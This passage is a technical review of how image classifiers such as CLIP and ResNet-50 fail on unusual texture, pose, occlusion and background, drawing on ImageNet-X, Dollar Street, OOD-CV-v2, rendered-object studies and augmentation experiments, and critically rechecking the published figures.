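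The newer encoders may not have the same profile, because they have improved so much on other difficult photographs. *DINOv3* reports 86.9% accuracy for its largest model on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and 84.6% for SigLIP 2. The two models are also close on ObjectNet, at 79.0% and 78.6%, although only SigLIP 2 was trained with captions. They differ much more on digitally corrupted images, where DINOv3 has an error score of 19.6 and SigLIP 2 has 30.0. None of these test sets identifies the factors behind the remaining mistakes. In Leinberger's rendered scenes, DINOv2 and DINOv3 held up much better than ResNet-50 but still had trouble with objects seen from above.

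*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) measures the accuracy of multimodal language models on relabelled ImageNet photographs but does not break the results down by factor. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) finds that such models become steadily less reliable as objects get smaller, until performance reaches a floor. It also finds that they handle some orientations well and others badly, and that they tend to infer what an object is from its surroundings.

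Adding a language model to CLIP does not reliably help with unusual pictures either. Tu and colleagues tested LLaVA, which connects a frozen CLIP-type image network to a language model, on computer-generated pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, materials or textures. Each question offered the right class and three wrong ones. When the wrong classes were the ones CLIP rated most likely, CLIP got 13% of the texture questions right, and the best LLaVA version with the same image network got 42%. But those questions targeted CLIP's mistakes, which is why it did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. On the same questions, SigLIP got 65% right by itself and at most 48% when connected to a language model.

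## The same labels on household photographs

The results on human-labelled factors so far all come from the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs. If those happened to include unusually hard photographs of sheep or snakes, every survey would be wrong in the same way. In *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues applied the sixteen factor labels to photographs from a different collection, Dollar Street.

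Dollar Street shows stoves, toothbrushes, sofas and other everyday things in homes around the world, and records each household's country and monthly income. *The Dollar Street Dataset* (Rojas et al., 2022) describes images from homes without internet access and with incomes as low as $26.99 a month. A collection gathered from the web would contain few such pictures. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) had already tested six recognition systems on Dollar Street and found a gap in accuracy between richer and poorer homes. It suggested that household items look different across incomes and appear in different places; a toothbrush, for example, may be in a home without a bathroom. The factor labels offered a way to check this explanation.

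### What changed from ImageNet-X

Gustafson and colleagues used the same form with new annotators to label a new set of about 14,000 photographs, all those whose classes also exist in ImageNet-21K. They report twelve annotators from Indonesia in the main text and ten from South East Asia in the appendix.

The researchers again used a ResNet-50 to choose the three prototypical images for each class, but it classified household photographs poorly at first. They ran the whole dataset through the network to adjust its normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, to the new pictures. Where the network still got no photograph of a class right, they picked that class's prototypical images by hand.

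They also counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the model's top five, whereas the ImageNet-X surveys mostly used top-1 accuracy. CLIP chooses from the names of Dollar Street's classes, which number about a hundred. Most of the other models choose from the thousands of classes in ImageNet-21K, which the researchers then match to Dollar Street's. CLIP probably has the easier task, so its lead over the other models is weak evidence that it is the better model.

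### Six models with similar weaknesses

CLIP ViT-B/32's highest prevalence shifts (error ratios minus 1) were for texture (+0.88), object blocking (+0.76) and smaller (+0.73). If the labelled photographs have the same mix of incomes as the paper's table of image counts, CLIP gets about 18% of all photographs wrong and about 33% of those marked for texture. About 660 photographs would be marked for texture, so the texture ratio has a margin of error of about ±0.2.

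Gustafson and colleagues compared six models:

- CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image network
- CLIP with a ResNet-101
- a ViT
- a ResNet-50
- BEiT, a transformer pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images
- MLP-Mixer, which cuts images into patches like a ViT but processes them with simpler layers

Texture, object blocking and shape ranked high for all six models. The paper shows the ratios only as bars, so it is hard to tell how closely the models agree.

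These three factors were also among the six hardest in ImageNet-X. Two others of those six, subcategory and multiple objects, are not among the five worst factors for any of the six models here. Multiple objects may be easier because of the scoring, since a model with five guesses can name the table and the lamp as well as the sofa. Subcategory may be easier because Dollar Street's classes are broad. It has only one class for radios, so an unusual radio can't be mistaken for another type of radio, whereas an unusual terrier in ImageNet can look like one of the other terrier classes.

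Gustafson and colleagues also reported, in the first version of the study, that the choice of image network can matter. On photographs marked "larger", CLIP scored 80.4% with a ViT and 73.9% with a ResNet. But only about 50 photographs had that label. The percentages fit 37 and 34 correct answers out of 46, a difference of three photographs.

The study is only a partly independent replication. Three of its six authors also worked on ImageNet-X, and both studies used the same annotation form and the same method for choosing prototypical images. The ResNet-50 that chose those images also seems to be essentially one of the six models tested. If the form or the selection method makes texture look harder than it is, both studies would share the mistake. But because the photographs are new, the texture result is unlikely to have come from a few odd pictures in ImageNet. The evidence that texture,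 blocking and shape are hard is therefore stronger than before, while the evidence on subcategory and multiple objects is now more mixed.

### How much of the income gap comes from texture?

All of the models did worse on photographs from poorer homes:

| Model | High income | Middle income | Low income | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 73.4% | 22.3 points |
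| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 92.6% | 83.4% | 66.9% | 25.7 points |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 91.2% | 82.9% | 68.2% | 23.0 points |
| SEER (self-supervised) | 89.6% | 81.7% | 64.3% | 25.3 points |
| ViT | 88.3% | 79.9% | 61.3% | 27.0 points |
| MLP-Mixer | 88.3% | 79.9% | 61.9% | 26.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 77.4% | 58.4% | 28.1 points |
| BEiT | 64.9% | 60.4% | 51.7% | 13.2 points |

BEiT has the smallest gap mainly because it also does badly on photographs from rich homes.

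Annotators ticked texture on 10.2% of low-income photographs, 4.2% of middle-income ones and 2.0% of high-income ones. A model that has trouble with unusual textures will therefore make more texture-related mistakes on photographs of poor homes, even if such textures are equally hard for it at every income level. A weakness that all models share can thus affect some people much more than others.

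Texture can explain only a small part of the gap, though. Even if CLIP ViT-B/32 got every low-income photograph with a texture tick wrong, those errors would account for only 10.2 points of its 33.1% error rate in that group. It would still get about 25% of the remaining low-income photographs wrong, compared with 7.4% of all high-income photographs.

The published ratios by income make texture look more important than this. Gustafson and colleagues report a shift of +1.7 for texture in the low-income group, which is a ratio of 2.7. If they had compared low-income mistakes with low-income photographs, CLIP would have gotten 89% of that group's texture photographs wrong (2.7 × 33.1%). Combined with the middle-income ratio, that would make CLIP's error rate on all texture photographs at least 48%, but the overall ratio implies about 33%.

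The figures do fit together if the comparison was with photographs of all incomes, about 4.8% of which have a texture tick. Texture photographs then make up 13% of CLIP's low-income mistakes (2.7 × 4.8%). They also make up 10.2% of all low-income photographs, so the ratio within the group is:

13% / 10.2% ≈ 1.3

The same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.8 for middle-income homes. On this reading, the figure for poor homes is high mostly because annotators ticked texture so often there, and texture raises CLIP's error rate less in poor homes than in middle-income ones.

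Object blocking (+1.2) and darker (+0.9) also had high shifts in the low-income group. Annotators ticked most factors other than texture about equally often at all incomes, so these two figures may need less correction than texture's. If so, blocked objects are a bigger problem than texture within low-income photographs. In the high-income group, smaller had the highest shift (+2.8), and texture was not among the top five.

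The texture ticks may depend on income. ResNet-50 is much more accurate on photographs from rich homes, so most of the photographs it classifies with the highest confidence probably come from those homes. If the three prototypical floors are tiled, for example, an earth floor gets a texture tick. The public annotations include each household's income, so researchers could check whether the prototypical images come from rich homes.

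The results by country are less consistent. For CLIP, texture has the highest ratio in 10 of 47 countries, including India, Nigeria and Rwanda. Background ranks first in 14 countries, and "smaller" ranks first in four, including the United States and China. Some of these countries probably have too few photographs for a reliable ranking. The researchers also required more than five photographs per factor, which could remove rare factors in countries with few photographs and leave common ones such as background at the top.

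Gustafson and colleagues also looked for other explanations. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with image resolution and only weakly correlated (at most 0.22) with the number of ImageNet-21K photographs of the class. The second result suggests that a shortage of toothbrush photographs, for example, is not the main problem, although a training set could contain thousands of photographs of plastic toothbrushes and none of chewing sticks.

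### Clay pots labelled as refrigerators

A Dollar Street label often describes what a household uses an object for. A family's "refrigerator" may be a clay pot, and its "toothbrush" a stick. During the factor labelling, annotators disagreed with the object label on 2,476 photographs (18.1%).

To find out whether people from a photograph's own region would accept these labels, Gustafson and colleagues collected 12,507 more opinions, about five per photograph. (The paper reports 79 annotators from six countries in the main text but 44 from five in the appendix.) Annotators from the same region rejected the disputed labels about half the time (49.1%), and those from elsewhere 46.8%. The researchers conclude that regional differences in perception are not a significant source of variation.

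Disputed labels could explain part of the texture result. An annotator who compares a clay pot with three metal refrigerators has good reason to tick texture, colour and shape. CLIP will probably not classify the pot as a refrigerator, and its answer then counts as a texture mistake even if it correctly identifies the object as a pot.

Toilet paper is probably the clearest case. In low-income homes, CLIP's mistakes on this class have shifts of +3.3 for texture and +2.7 for shape. But it was also the most disputed class, with 88.4% disagreement in the second check. Annotators' suggestions for the three most disputed classes (toilet paper, refrigerators and toothbrushes) included "bucket", "leaf", "clay pots" and "hand".

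The result for sofas has a similar problem. Gustafson and colleagues report a shift of +7.2 for texture among African sofas and suggest that CLIP relies too much on texture. This shift is equivalent to a ratio of 8.2, which is possible within a group only if the model misclassifies at most 12% of it. African sofas are among the classes on which CLIP does worst, so this figure must also come from a comparison with a broader set of photographs. For sofas in low-income homes, texture is not among the top three factors, although more than half of the African photographs come from such homes. In the second check, annotators rejected the label "sofas" in 77.8% of cases.

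In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, a separate group (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to name the object in each Dollar Street photograph and corrected some of the names by hand. On average across classes, the original label did not match the object in 38.25% of photographs. Software decided what counted as a mismatch, so the figure may include some harmless differences in wording. The group then replaced the labels given to CLIP with descriptions of what objects are for, such as "object that provides a place to sleep". This narrowed the gap between high- and low-income homes by a median of 6 percentage points, so some of the gap comes from the choice of words.

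About 18% of photographs have disputed labels, and CLIP gets a similar share wrong. These could be mostly the same photographs. The published data record whether the annotator accepted each label, so anyone could recalculate the error ratios without the disputed photographs, but Gustafson and colleagues do not report doing so.

### What the factor labels can say about causes

Gustafson and colleagues also tested whether accuracy falls most for the classes that vary most with income. For each class, they compared the mix of ticked factors in two income groups using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical mixes and grows as they diverge. Roofs, ceilings and diapers varied a lot between rich and poor homes, while pens and phones hardly varied. The drop in accuracy was three times as large for the quarter of classes that varied most as for the quarter that varied least.

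This fits the idea that unfamiliar appearance causes the mistakes, but disputed labels would produce the same pattern. If photographs of clay pots in poor homes are labelled "refrigerators", both the mix of factors and the accuracy will change with income. The first version of the study said the factor labels "can explain" the gaps between groups. The final version calls the labels "indicative" of these gaps and describes the analysis as "inherently not causal". The researchers came closer to a causal test with a ResNet-50 trained to rely less on texture.

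No later study seems to have used these factor labels to score newer models. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) tested 27 ImageNet models on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs, but without the factors. *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the factor study, tested 98 models by region. The gap in top-1 accuracy between Europe and Africa was more than three times as large for the best models as for the least accurate. Part of this difference is expected, because a model with low accuracy everywhere cannot have a large gap.

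An earlier version of that paper, *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), reports an experiment that helps explain the gap between regions. The researchers froze a ViT trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into a class, on Dollar Street photographs. Accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. On GeoDE, a separate collection of household objects, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points without any training on its photographs. The frozen network must already have distinguished many of the objects it had been getting wrong, so much of the regional gap came from how the last layer matched the network's descriptions to class names.

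## Tests that change one factor at a time, and the disagreement over pose

Most ImageNet photographs differ from typical ones in several ways at once, so the factor labels cannot show how much damage one factor does by itself. To isolate a factor, researchers have collected photographs in which only that factor is unusual, or made pictures by computer and changed one factor at a time. The results broadly agree with ImageNet-X on blocked objects and unusual textures but seem to disagree on pose. Pose was one of the easier factors in the ImageNet-X survey, but in some of these tests it does the most damage.

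### Photographs with one unusual factor

*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on ten classes: aeroplanes, bicycles, boats, buses, cars, chairs, dining tables, motorbikes, sofas and trains. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data, so a factor counts as unusual if it differs from the 8,532 training photographs. ImageNet-X annotators, by contrast, compared each photograph with only three others.

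To find unusual photographs, the researchers searched Google and Baidu for phrases such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman". They discarded results with more than one unusual factor, and three annotators removed training photographs that looked too much like the test photographs. The researchers also used existing annotations of each object's three-dimensional orientation and shape to keep certain poses and shapes out of the training set. For occlusion, the only artificial factor, software pasted cut-out animals, plants and people over ordinary photographs, hiding 40–60% of the object.

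They then took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on the ten classes, and tested it on pictures cropped to the object. The table gives its accuracy with ordinary training and with three kinds of augmentation:

| Unusual factor | Test pictures | ResNet-50 | With style transfer | With AugMix | With PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,887 | 83.9% | 81.2% | 84.5% | 85.3% |
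| Pose | 1,426 | 76.1% | 75.6% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| Weather | 1,282 | 71.5% | 69.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| Shape | 2,250 | 68.7% | 65.6% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| Texture | 1,382 | 67.6% | 68.3% | 67.1% | 67.9% |
| Background | 1,643 | 65.1% | 63.4% | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| Occlusion | 5,779 | 58.5% | 56.7% | 59.7% | 59.8% |

Without augmentation, an unusual pose lowers ResNet-50's score by 7.8 points, the least of the six factors, while occlusion lowers it by 25.4. (The paper's text gives 15.4 for occlusion, which does not match its tables.) Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 4.6-point difference between pose and weather, but shape and texture are too close to rank. Some of the drop from occlusion may come from the odd look of pasted cut-outs.

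The mix of classes also differs between factors. Chairs, dining tables and sofas make up 51% of the texture photographs but only 14% of the pose photographs and 6% of the weather photographs. Furniture may well be harder to classify than vehicles, since a picture cropped to a dining table often includes chairs. If so, the results understate how much pose and weather interfere with classification.

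*OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which describes an earlier version of the collection, ranked the factors differently. It used the same ten classes and the same number of training photographs, but far fewer unusual ones. ResNet-50 scored 85.2% on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy fell by 16.0 points with unusual weather, 12.0 with unusual shape, 11.4 with unusual pose and only 6.5 with unusual background. In the later version, background went from the least damaging factor to the second most damaging, and pose from the middle to the least damaging, mostly because the researchers had collected more test photographs. The rankings evidently depend heavily on how unusual the chosen photographs are, so neither ranking measures how hard a factor is in general.

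Architecture mattered much less. Swin-T, a vision transformer, did slightly better than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs but lost accuracy on the unusual ones in much the same way. MobileNetV3, a smaller convolutional network, lost 8.2 points on pose and 26.3 on occlusion, also close to ResNet-50's losses.

### Augmentation and combinations of factors

Zhao and colleagues tried three kinds of augmentation, or ways of altering the training pictures. Style transfer repaints them to look like artworks, AugMix blends each picture with altered copies of itself, and PixMix mixes in abstract patterns such as fractals. They conclude that augmentation helps with changes in appearance (texture, background and weather) but not with changes in geometry (pose and shape).

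The classification results support a narrower version of this. AugMix and PixMix raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points in unusual weather and by almost 2 points on unusual backgrounds, but changed it by at most 0.5 points on texture, shape and pose. Style transfer helped slightly with texture and made everything else worse. According to the paper's text, augmentation slightly reduced performance on pose and shape in all experiments, but in the table AugMix slightly raised both.

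The contrast is clearer when the task is to estimate an object's orientation rather than name it. AugMix raised the share of correct orientation estimates from 51.4% to 56.7% for objects with unusual textures, but the share for unusual poses went from 45.2% to 44.8%. NeMo, a network with an explicit three-dimensional model of the object, reached 56.9% on unusual poses without augmentation. In object detection, however, where a model has to locate objects as well as name them, PixMix improved results on every factor, including pose and shape. So augmentation that doesn't turn the object can still help with unusual poses in some tasks.

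Combinations of unusual factors lowered accuracy more than their separate effects would predict. Alone, an unusual pose lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.8 points and an unusual background lowered it by 18.8. With both, accuracy would be 57.3% if the two losses added up, or about 53% if each factor independently multiplied the odds of a mistake, but it was 43.5%. An unusual pose therefore lowered accuracy by 21.6 points when the background was already unusual, almost three times as much as it did alone. The photographs with two unusual factors may also have been more extreme in each, which would explain part of the difference.

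### Rendered objects in evenly spaced poses

In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) had much tighter control because they rendered their pictures from three-dimensional models. They used 54 classes with 50 objects each and placed the objects in front of real photographs of sky, water, cities, homes or grass. Starting from a default value for each factor, such as an upright pose, they varied pose, position, size, lighting colour and background, separately and together, to make about 7 million pictures. When they varied pose alone, they used 101 equally spaced values.

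For their main test, they froze each pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on top of it, using objects in the default setting. They tested it on new objects of the same classes, first in the default setting and then with one factor changed. The table shows four of the eleven networks, with losses in percentage points:

| Network | Accuracy, default setting | Pose | Background | Size | Position | Lighting colour |
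|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.2% | −42.4 | −25.4 | −19.8 | −5.7 | −2.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.4% | −42.3 | −27.8 | −25.3 | −5.1 | −3.3 |
| ViT, ImageNet-21K | 78.9% | −39.9 | −20.4 | −26.7 | −7.0 | −0.9 |
| SimCLR | 73.3% | −51.1 | −33.9 | −28.0 | −5.9 | +1.1 |
| Average of all eleven | 72.3% | −42.0 | −26.2 | −22.7 | −5.8 | −2.1 |

Pose caused the largest loss in all eleven networks, and did so again when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network. Small differences between networks mean little, though, because most of the default-setting accuracies in the appendix are multiples of 1/54, which suggests that they were measured on one new object per class. This doesn't affect the ranking of the factors within a network, because every loss is measured from the same default accuracy.

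On the rendered objects, CLIP's loss on pose is close to the average, so there is no evidence here that its apparent weakness on pose in ImageNet-X comes from a particular difficulty with rotation.

Fine-tuning made the networks better at recognising upright objects, but they remained about as poor at recognising rotated ones. Average accuracy rose from 77.4% to 83.6% in the default setting and from 32.5% to 33.7% in varied poses. The drop in accuracy from varying the pose therefore grew, even though the networks did not get worse at recognising rotated objects. These averages exclude MAE, whose frozen features gave only 21% accuracy.

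Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether networks could learn about pose from varied examples. After fine-tuning only on objects in the default pose, the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K recognised 37.5% of new objects in varied poses. When 95% of the training objects appeared in varied poses, it recognised 73.8%, still below the 81.9% it reached on varied positions with similar training.

Networks transferred little of what they learned about one class to others. When only half of the classes appeared in varied poses during training, accuracy on the other half was on average 60 points lower. Training on many rotated chairs may therefore not teach a network to recognise a rotated bus.

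### Generated pictures of ImageNet classes

PUG-ImageNet is a set of photorealistic renderings of ImageNet classes with labels for pose, size, texture and other factors. Vishniakov and colleagues tested their matched ConvNeXt and ViT models on ten of its factors. ConvNeXt was more accurate on nearly all of them, with both supervised and CLIP training, and in six of seven comparisons across model sizes. The supervised models did better than the CLIP models, probably because they are also more accurate on ImageNet. The results are accuracies rather than drops from a default setting, so ConvNeXt may just be better with rendered pictures in general.

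*Concept Regions Matter* introduces COVAR, a test set that comes closer to real photographs. The researchers took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place every object on 20 new backgrounds. They then edited these pictures with Zero123++, which generates other views of an object from a single picture, to change the viewpoint, and with Stable Diffusion to extend the scene around an object so that the object looked smaller.

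They tested 18 CLIP and SigLIP models without any further training. Averaging their published results gives:

| Change, in addition to the new background | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.0% |
| Cropped around the centre | 59.9% |
| Mirrored left to right | 58.5% |
| Shifted within the frame | 58.4% |
| Tilted by up to 45 degrees | 51.3% |
| Upside down | 43.2% |
| Smaller object | 31.1% |
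| New viewpoint | 29.7% |

The paper calls scale the most challenging change, but 12 of the 18 models were less accurate on new viewpoints than on new scales. Shrinking an object made models rely more on its surroundings. For one ViT-B/16 model, the share of mistakes that the researchers traced to the background rose from 14.2% to 30.5% when objects shrank. The share was 15.7% with new viewpoints, so most of those mistakes have some other cause.

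One possible cause is the generated pictures. If Zero123++ generates the back of an object badly, a vision model's failure to recognise it counts as a viewpoint mistake, even though a person might not recognise the object either. The figures for mirrored, shifted and tilted pictures are more reliable because those changes mostly preserve the original object.

### Why pose ranks low in ImageNet-X

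Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares pose with. The one-factor tests compare unusual poses with ordinary pictures, while an error ratio compares them with all photographs, many of which are difficult for other reasons. On OOD-CV-v2, ResNet-50's error rate is 16.1% on ordinary pictures, 23.9% on pose pictures and about 31% on all test pictures. Dividing the pose rate by the overall rate gives an error ratio of 0.77, which makes pose look easy, even though an unusual pose raises the error rate by about half compared with ordinary pictures. Measured by error ratio, OOD-CV-v2 and ImageNet-X agree.

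However, they cannot both be reconciled in this way with the results for rendered objects, because pose did more damage there than background or size in every network.

The ceiling on error ratios for common factors explains only some of the remaining disagreement. Suppose ResNet-50 had an error rate of 65% on ImageNet photographs marked for pose, as it did on rendered objects in varied poses, and 23% on all other photographs, as it did in the default setting. If every tick counted, pose would have an error ratio of only 1.15, because four fifths of the photographs have this tick. If only top factors counted, the ratio would be about 1.8, close to those of the hardest factors, but the survey found pose among the easy ones. The poses in ImageNet must therefore raise the error rate much less than the rendered ones do.

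Choosing a single top factor may hide more of the damage from unusual poses, because a mistake on an unusual pose is often attributed to whatever else is unusual in the photograph. The results for combined factors suggest that the pose could have contributed as much to such a mistake as the other factor.

The pose label also covers an object's position in the frame, which has little effect on most models. In COVAR, models lose less than one point when an object is shifted or mirrored. In the rendered study, models lose 5.8 points when position changes and 42.0 when pose changes. If half of the photographs marked for pose differed only in position, and the losses matched those in the rendered study, the average loss for the group would be about 24 points. That is slightly less than the loss for background, whereas the loss for pose alone is far greater.

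The breadth of the pose label cannot be the whole explanation. In OOD-CV-v2, the pictures are cropped to the object and pose refers only to three-dimensional orientation, but pose still has the mildest effect of any factor.

The rarity of the poses seems to matter more. Most ImageNet photographs are marked for pose, in both the training and validation sets, so models see many such poses during training. The rendered study uses evenly spaced angles, so a view that people rarely photograph, such as a bus from below, counts as much as a common one.

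OOD-CV-v2 falls between the two. Its pose pictures show orientations missing from its own training set, but people still chose to photograph the objects that way. ResNet-50 had also trained on ImageNet, which is one source of the OOD-CV-v2 photographs, so many of these poses would not have been new to it. We would therefore expect a modest loss on pose. COVAR's results also fit this explanation, at least for tilted and upside-down objects, since turning a picture upside down causes twice as much loss as tilting it. COVAR's large loss on new viewpoints fits less well, because many new viewpoints should be ordinary.

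Large training sets make it harder to say what counts as rare. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found many examples of noise, blur and other supposedly unusual damage in LAION. They argue that good results on older tests may therefore show only that a model has seen such pictures before. They studied distortions, but the same could be true of pose, since a view of a motorbike that is missing from 8,532 photographs may be common among 400 million.

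Training only on upright objects also exaggerates the effect of pose in the rendered study. We can check this with zero-shot CLIP, which Ibrahim and colleagues tested without training it on any rendered objects. Its accuracy was 30.1% in the default setting, 16.0% when pose varied, 18.4% when size varied and 23.6% when the background varied. Pose still lowered accuracy the most, but only slightly more than size. With a classifier trained on upright objects, CLIP lost more than twice as much accuracy from pose as from size. The comparison is rough because zero-shot CLIP's starting accuracy was low, but a second CLIP model, trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, gave nearly the same result.

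Models probably recognize objects fairly well in the poses people usually photograph and badly in many others. ImageNet-X mostly measures the usual poses, so its low ranking for pose is weak evidence of how models would perform on images taken from unusual angles, such as those from a drone. A better test would use real photographs of the same objects from every direction, and report the error rate at each angle along with how common that angle is in the training data.

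### Why knowing an object's pose is different from recognising it

Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, tested whether a network's internal description of a picture contains information about pose. They used 125 objects, including industrial parts, toys and household goods, with 162 renderings of each from known angles. They gave a frozen network a picture of one of the objects and ranked the renderings by how closely their descriptions matched the picture's. If the network encodes pose well, the top renderings should show the object at nearly the same angle.

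They scored the top five renderings on a scale where 1 is the best possible selection. (A random selection would still score well above 0, because a rendering earns partial credit if its angle is only somewhat wrong.) These are results for seven of the ten families of models, using each network's last layer:

| Family | Rendered picture | Real photograph |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.736 |
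| MAE | 0.925 | 0.713 |
| DINOv3 | 0.912 | 0.692 |
| CLIP | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| BEiT | 0.867 | 0.577 |
| Original supervised ViT | 0.841 | 0.571 |
| DeiT III, supervised | 0.879 | 0.524 |

The families differ much more on real photographs than on renderings. On average over the 31 networks, 8% of the top five matches for renderings were more than 90 degrees off, compared with 44% for real photographs. Larger networks did not always do better. When each network's best layer was used, the smallest DINOv3 scored 0.777 on real photographs, effectively tying with the largest DINOv2, which scored 0.771 and has about 50 times as many parameters. The families also differ in their training data and methods, so Yeasmin and colleagues cannot attribute the differences in results to the training objective alone.

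Occlusion made pose harder to determine. As the visible part of an object shrank to under a quarter, DINOv2's scores fell the least, and those of BEiT and the original supervised ViT fell the most. DeiT III's scores hardly changed, but only because they were low even for fully visible objects. Using the known angles between renderings to smooth out inconsistent scores often improved the matches, but it made them worse in 41% of cases when less than a quarter of the object was visible.

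PoseBench compares pictures of one object and doesn't test whether a model can identify it, so none of these scores is a classification error rate. A classifier needs to give a chair the same label from the front and from above, and it can do so whether its network keeps or discards information about the angle. A network might also encode the angle accurately and still misclassify the chair seen from above as a table.

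A model can have one of these abilities without the other. DeiT III has the lowest PoseBench score on real photographs, yet the supervised ViT that Vishniakov and colleagues tested is a DeiT III model with 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet. MAE has one of the highest scores, but in the rendered study a simple classifier on frozen MAE features recognised only 21% of new objects in their default pose. A high PoseBench score is useful when choosing a model for a robot that has to grasp a part at the right angle, but it does not show that the model will recognise the part from any angle.

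## Training experiments with augmentation and reduced texture reliance

Trained models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which part of their training shaped their mistakes. To find that out, researchers have to train the same network repeatedly and change one thing at a time, as Youbi Idrissi and colleagues did with three kinds of augmentation. Other groups have tested whether networks recognise objects by their surfaces, a popular explanation for the high error ratios on "texture" photographs.

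### Cropping, colour jitter and blur

In every run, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 80 epochs (complete passes through the training set), with the same optimiser settings and the same order of photographs. Only the random seed and the strength of one augmentation varied. They trained several copies at each setting, so that they could tell the effect of the augmentation from chance differences between runs. They tested these augmentations:

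- Random cropping cuts out part of a photograph and enlarges it. The smallest permitted crop ranged from the whole picture, which means no cropping, down to 8% of its area, the usual setting.
- Colour jitter changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. At full strength, it altered 80% of the pictures, and the same procedure turned half of them grey and inverted the bright areas in 30%.
- Gaussian blur smooths away fine detail. The strongest setting exceeded the blur that self-supervised training normally uses.

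The paper charts the statistically significant changes in error ratio:

| Augmentation | Ratio fell | Ratio rose | Changed, direction not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | pose, partial view, pattern | subcategory, smaller, background | – |
| Colour jitter | colour, darker, larger | pose | background, smaller |
| Gaussian blur | texture, subcategory, colour | pose | background, brighter |

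For cropping, the table combines two accounts that do not fully agree. The main text lists subcategory as the only factor where cropping hurts, while the chart's caption lists smaller and background. The caption also describes cropped networks as both less and more robust to background in one sentence, and mentions an effect on texture that the chart does not include.

Colour jitter only slightly harms performance on pose, although the paper's abstract singles out this effect. The chart's axis for pose runs only from about 0.78 to 0.82, so pose remained an easy factor at every jitter strength. The axes cover much wider ranges for partial view under cropping (1.0 to 1.4) and for texture under blur (1.0 to 2.0).

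Repeating the training does not remove the sampling error in small groups. For a network with 76% accuracy, each of the 45 "brighter" photographs changes that factor's ratio by 0.09, so the full range of the axis, from 0.8 to 1.2, corresponds to about four photographs.

### Why every benefit came with a side effect

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the benefits of augmentation always come with harm to unexpected factors. This result is almost inevitable when using top factors and error ratios, because the ratios, weighted by group size, must average 1. If one falls, at least one other must rise.

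The sizes of the changes fit this explanation. Under cropping, the axes for pose and background each span about 0.075. Pose and background are top factors for almost equal numbers of photographs, so if background alone offset a fall of 0.075 in pose, it would rise by about 0.077. Under colour jitter, if pose alone offset a fall of 0.05 in colour, it would rise by 0.02, about half the span of the pose axis.

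A higher ratio therefore doesn't mean that the network made more mistakes. Suppose that cropping raised overall accuracy from 72% to 76%, and that the ratios moved from one end of their axes to the other:

| Factor | Ratio without cropping | Ratio with strong cropping | Error rate without cropping | Error rate with strong cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1.03 | 1.10 | 29% | 26% |
| Smaller | 1.4 | 1.6 | 39% | 38% |
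| Subcategory | 1.8 | 2.0 | 50% | 48% |

All three factors would count as harmed, even though the network would make fewer mistakes on each. The paper does not report the overall accuracy of these runs, so it is unclear whether any of the side effects were real losses.

The results for blur have a related problem. Error ratios move towards 1 as a network becomes less accurate, and training on heavily blurred pictures may well make it less accurate on sharp ones. If texture triples the odds of a mistake, its ratio is 2.0 at 76% accuracy but 1.5 at 50%. Over the same range, pose would go from 0.78 to 0.84. The researchers found this pattern, with hard factors improving and pose getting worse. The axes extend further than these figures, so lower accuracy could explain the whole pattern only if accuracy fell a very long way. But without the missing accuracies, readers can't confirm the paper's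 own explanation either, which is that blur forces the network to use something other than texture.

The result for partial view is the most convincing. Cropping usually raises accuracy, which should push the ratio of a hard factor up, but this ratio fell from around 1.4 towards 1, probably because each crop is itself a partial view and the network therefore trains on many of them. Cropping also enlarges the remaining objects, so the training images contain fewer small ones, which may be why the ratio for "smaller" rose.

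### Tailoring augmentation to classes

If colour jitter helps with some factors and hurts others, it could be used only for the classes that need it. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues looked for groups of classes with a prevalence shift above 1 for darker, colour or larger, the factors that jitter had helped with. The 402 classes in these groups received colour jitter on top of the usual cropping. They compared the resulting network with networks trained with cropping alone, jitter alone, or both for every class. They show the results in a bar chart but do not say whether tailoring the jitter helped.

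That is doubtful, partly because chance probably decided some of the 402 choices. Within a single group of classes, the ratio for a rare factor such as "darker" can depend on one or two photographs. Augmenting one class can also change the mistakes on another.

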